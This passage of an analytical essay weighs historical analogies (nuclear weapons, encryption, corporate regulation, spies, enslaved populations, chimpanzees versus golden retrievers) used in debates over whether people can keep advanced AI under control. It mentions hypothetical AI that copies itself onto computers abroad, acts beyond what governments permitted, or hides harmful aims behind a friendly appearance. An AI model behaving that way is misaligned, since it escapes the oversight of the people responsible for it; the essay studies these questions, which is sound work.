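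Kapoor and Narayanan have a better objection to the nuclear precedent, based on materials rather than agency. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to Thompson, they point out that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no similar physical bottleneck for AI, and think rivals can match the leading models within months. The general principle behind this objection would be that we can learn little about enforcing limits on AI from technologies that needed a scarce material.

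That principle passes the test because it rules out nuclear weapons as a precedent but not encryption software, one of the precedents Kapoor and Narayanan prefer. The US government tried to restrict encryption with export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software, but court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions. A supporter of treaties can still dispute the facts about advanced chips by arguing that they are to AI what uranium is to nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that export controls on chips cause a delay of a few months at most, because models that anyone can download aren't far behind the best ones.

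A person can consistently reject nuclear weapons as evidence that people will control AI and still cite them in favour of a treaty. They are inconsistent only if they say, as Harari did on stage, that we have never seen anything like AI, and mean this to rule out every conclusion drawn from past technologies. The nuclear precedent is also limited as evidence about treaties, because a warhead stays in its bunker until somebody moves it, whereas an AI system that governments had agreed to permit could do something they hadn't agreed to.

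The objection about agency is stronger against a comparison with nuclear power. Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better guide than nuclear weapons to accidents with civilian AI. They argue that countries never raced to build unsafe reactors because an accident does most of its harm at home. This reasoning is weaker for an agent that could copy itself onto computers abroad. They mention that possibility but treat it as a problem of misalignment, which they consider speculative.

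### Precedents that were agents

Harari's objection does not rule out any precedent in which people controlled, or failed to control, something that could make decisions. Companies, for example, audit expenses because employees can decide to cheat, and they limit who can open which files for much the same reason. When Narayanan and Kapoor recommend audits and least privilege for AI, they are partly drawing on this experience with human agents, so pointing out that AI is also an agent is not enough to answer them.

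AI Futures Project gives a more specific answer. It accepts that these methods might work indefinitely if AI remains unagentic and not very intelligent, but it expects neither condition to hold. It argues that ordinary computer security is good enough against ordinary criminals but not against a spy agency with the resources of a state. Intelligence services therefore use security software but also try to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the enemy. The group concludes that developers need both AI systems that don't want to harm them and barriers in case the systems do. Harari's objection doesn't apply to this precedent, because spies are agents.

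The objection also doesn't rule out corporations as precedents, since they pursue aims that may not match what any of their staff want and have often resisted control. Narayanan and Kapoor list American industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, until regulation made them bear the costs. They admit that social media has gone worse, partly because it is hard to prove which harms the companies caused. The corporate record is mixed, but it is still evidence about controlling agents. A pessimist who wants to set it aside needs to point to another difference, such as that a corporation can't do anything without people, who may refuse an order or call a journalist.

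The forum post that accused pessimists of always finding some difference between AI and past cases used a grimmer example, the argument that people can control AI because they have controlled coerced populations for millennia. Enslaved people were plainly agents, so the pessimist in the post instead replies that they had limited power and broadly human goals, whereas a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien.

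One could also challenge the history, since enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose up in 1791 and founded Haiti in 1804. Apart from that challenge, the reply's point about being "more capable" is clearly relevant, because slaveholders stayed in control partly by keeping weapons, courts and often literacy to themselves. A more capable captive would have found more ways around these restrictions.

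"More alien" is harder to judge. Enslaved people revolted because they wanted what any human being wants. An AI that didn't object to being owned would have less reason to revolt, so strangeness could make AI easier to control. It could also make AI harder to control if it had strange goals that people would try to stop it from pursuing. The pessimist has to say something about which goals an AI is likely to have, beyond calling it alien.

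Animals are agents too, and Harari also compares AI with them. Soon after dismissing comparisons with the atom bomb and the printing press, he told The Nerve's audience that there is no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, and that chickens don't control humans. He can consistently reject the first comparisons and use the second if his principle is that we can learn little about controlling AI from things that couldn't make decisions, since chickens and humans can.

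### Changing the difference from case to case

The pessimist has now cited several ways that AI is different. Each may be reasonable to raise, but someone who uses them all can dismiss any reassuring precedent. The table applies three of them to the conclusion that people can keep AI under control.

| Precedent | Was not an agent | Resembled its controllers | Was less intelligent than its controllers |
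|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | falls | stands | falls |
| Coerced populations | stands | falls | stands |
| Corporations | stands | falls | stands |
| Dogs | stands | stands | falls |

No single column rules out all four precedents, but a pessimist can still reject them all by saying that bombs aren't agents, that enslaved people and company directors are human, and that dogs aren't clever. Someone who checked each objection separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

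An objector can easily find a difference between AI and each precedent. Suppose ten features could matter, and a typical precedent has an even chance of matching AI on each, independently of the others. The chance that it matches on all ten is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. An objector who may pick a new feature each time will almost never have to accept a precedent, and neither will an optimist who treats alarming precedents the same way.

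People can always name another way AI differs from past technologies. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, adds that cars changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets, whereas AI may be able to improve itself. This difference is serious, and Narayanan accepts that it could mark the end of his framework. But it mainly concerns how powerful AI will become, which is a separate question from whether people could control a powerful AI.

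The differences can be tested together by joining them with "or" and applying the result to everybody's precedents. The combined principle is that we can learn little about controlling AI from a case in which the controlled party wasn't an agent, resembled its controllers, or was less intelligent than they were. This rules out all the reassuring precedents in the table. It also rules out the disloyal spies, who are as human as their employers, and any dangerous animal that people have tried to tame. It doesn't rule out Harari's chickens, because humans are agents, don't resemble chickens and are more intelligent than they are.

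A pessimist can still cite human spies as a precedent by arguing that AI's differences strengthen it. If human spies are hard to guard against, a more capable AI should be harder. That is a fair argument about capability. But if the AI is also unlike humans, the pessimist still has to say what it would want, since spies are dangerous largely because of ordinary human motives such as money and loyalty to another country.

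The pessimist might instead say that each difference only weakens a precedent. If each difference halves a precedent's weight as evidence, coerced populations, corporations and spies keep half their weight, and nuclear weapons keep a quarter. A quarter is probably too low, since a bomb lacks agency and intelligence for much the same reason. The reassuring precedents would still count for something, and the pessimist would have to add up the evidence that remains.

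It would be better to choose one difference in advance than to rely on a changing set. The obvious candidate is that people have never had to control anything much more intelligent than themselves. This separates AI from bombs, dogs and coerced populations, and arguably from corporations. It matters because a more intelligent opponent will find weaknesses its controllers overlooked. The difference doesn't apply to chickens, so it also passes the test. On this account, agency matters because an intelligent system can't threaten anyone unless it can act.

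This leaves the pessimist with very little history to rely on. Humans are the only species that has ever been far more intelligent than the rest, and no other species has tried to control them. The lack of successful examples is therefore weak evidence that control is impossible. Other species also didn't build humans, choose what humans learned or test them before release. An optimist can cite that difference, but must then be careful about using coerced populations as a precedent, since nobody built them either.

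The principle also matters only if AI becomes much more intelligent than the people controlling it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI should instead be compared with people who have AI to help them. They grant that computers are far better than people at chess, but in 2025 they made the testable predictions that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained teams with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level, and notes that better methods have kept overtaking the best human forecasters since the 1980s.

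### Google Maps, chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Matthew Barnett raised the problem of changing standards in 2024, before he co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he collected comparisons people had used for AI, including octopuses, an engineered virus and the sorcerer's apprentice. He thought people often chose them for the feeling they evoke, and his main example came from Rob Wiblin's podcast interview with Ajeya Cotra.

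Cotra had relayed a comparison between AI and a lion cub or baby chimpanzee raised at home. The animal may be cute and well brought up, but it is a different kind of creature and could tear off your face when it grows up. Wiblin then suggested that people who aren't worried might see AI as a tool that somebody designed, and reason that our tools have never spun out of control. Cotra offered Google Maps as an example of such a tool, but objected to the comparison because nobody writes an AI system by hand.

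Barnett agreed with her about Google Maps. He asked whether the chimpanzee was much better, and why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever.

On a narrow reading, Cotra's reason is that we can learn little about AI's behaviour from things whose behaviour somebody wrote by hand. Nobody wrote a chimpanzee's behaviour, so she can reject the comparison with Google Maps and keep the one with chimpanzees without applying the double standard that Barnett suspects here.

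But nobody wrote a golden retriever's behaviour either, so her reason can't explain why she picked the more frightening animal. If we read her reason more broadly, to mean that a good precedent must come about in much the same way as AI, it favours the retriever. People bred retrievers over many generations to be good company, and AI developers also shape their systems to suit people. A pet chimpanzee's ancestors lived in the wild, where nobody chose which of them would breed.

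The best reply on Cotra's behalf came from a reader of the post, who argued that many people compare AI to a child and assume that good treatment will make it good, whereas the chimpanzee example shows that upbringing may not be enough. Cotra was also answering a request for mental pictures, not trying to prove that AI is dangerous. Barnett accepted that the example shows a friendly-looking AI could turn out badly, but denied that it shows this is likely. He said he saw no strong reason to think that AI's friendly appearance is deceptive.

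Barnett has the stronger argument about chimpanzees. They show that upbringing can fail, which the example of a golden retriever doesn't refute, but they don't show how often training an AI will fail. To argue that it probably will, Cotra would need a reason to think that training changes an AI's dispositions as little as growing up in a human household changes a chimpanzee's. She could also argue from AI's future abilities, as Harari does, but neither animal is cleverer than its owner, so that argument wouldn't make the chimpanzee a better comparison than the retriever.

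Barnett wanted people to give up most such comparisons and argue about the details of AI. Another reader objected that Barnett's picture of AI's future, which he called a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, was itself reasoning by analogy "with extra steps". Barnett had said that he included the picture for comparison and not as an argument. The reader who defended Cotra proposed more modestly that people present any analogy with a plausible rival and explain why AI is closer to one than the other. Someone who mentioned the chimpanzee would then also have to mention the retriever, and say whether training an AI is more like raising an animal or breeding one.
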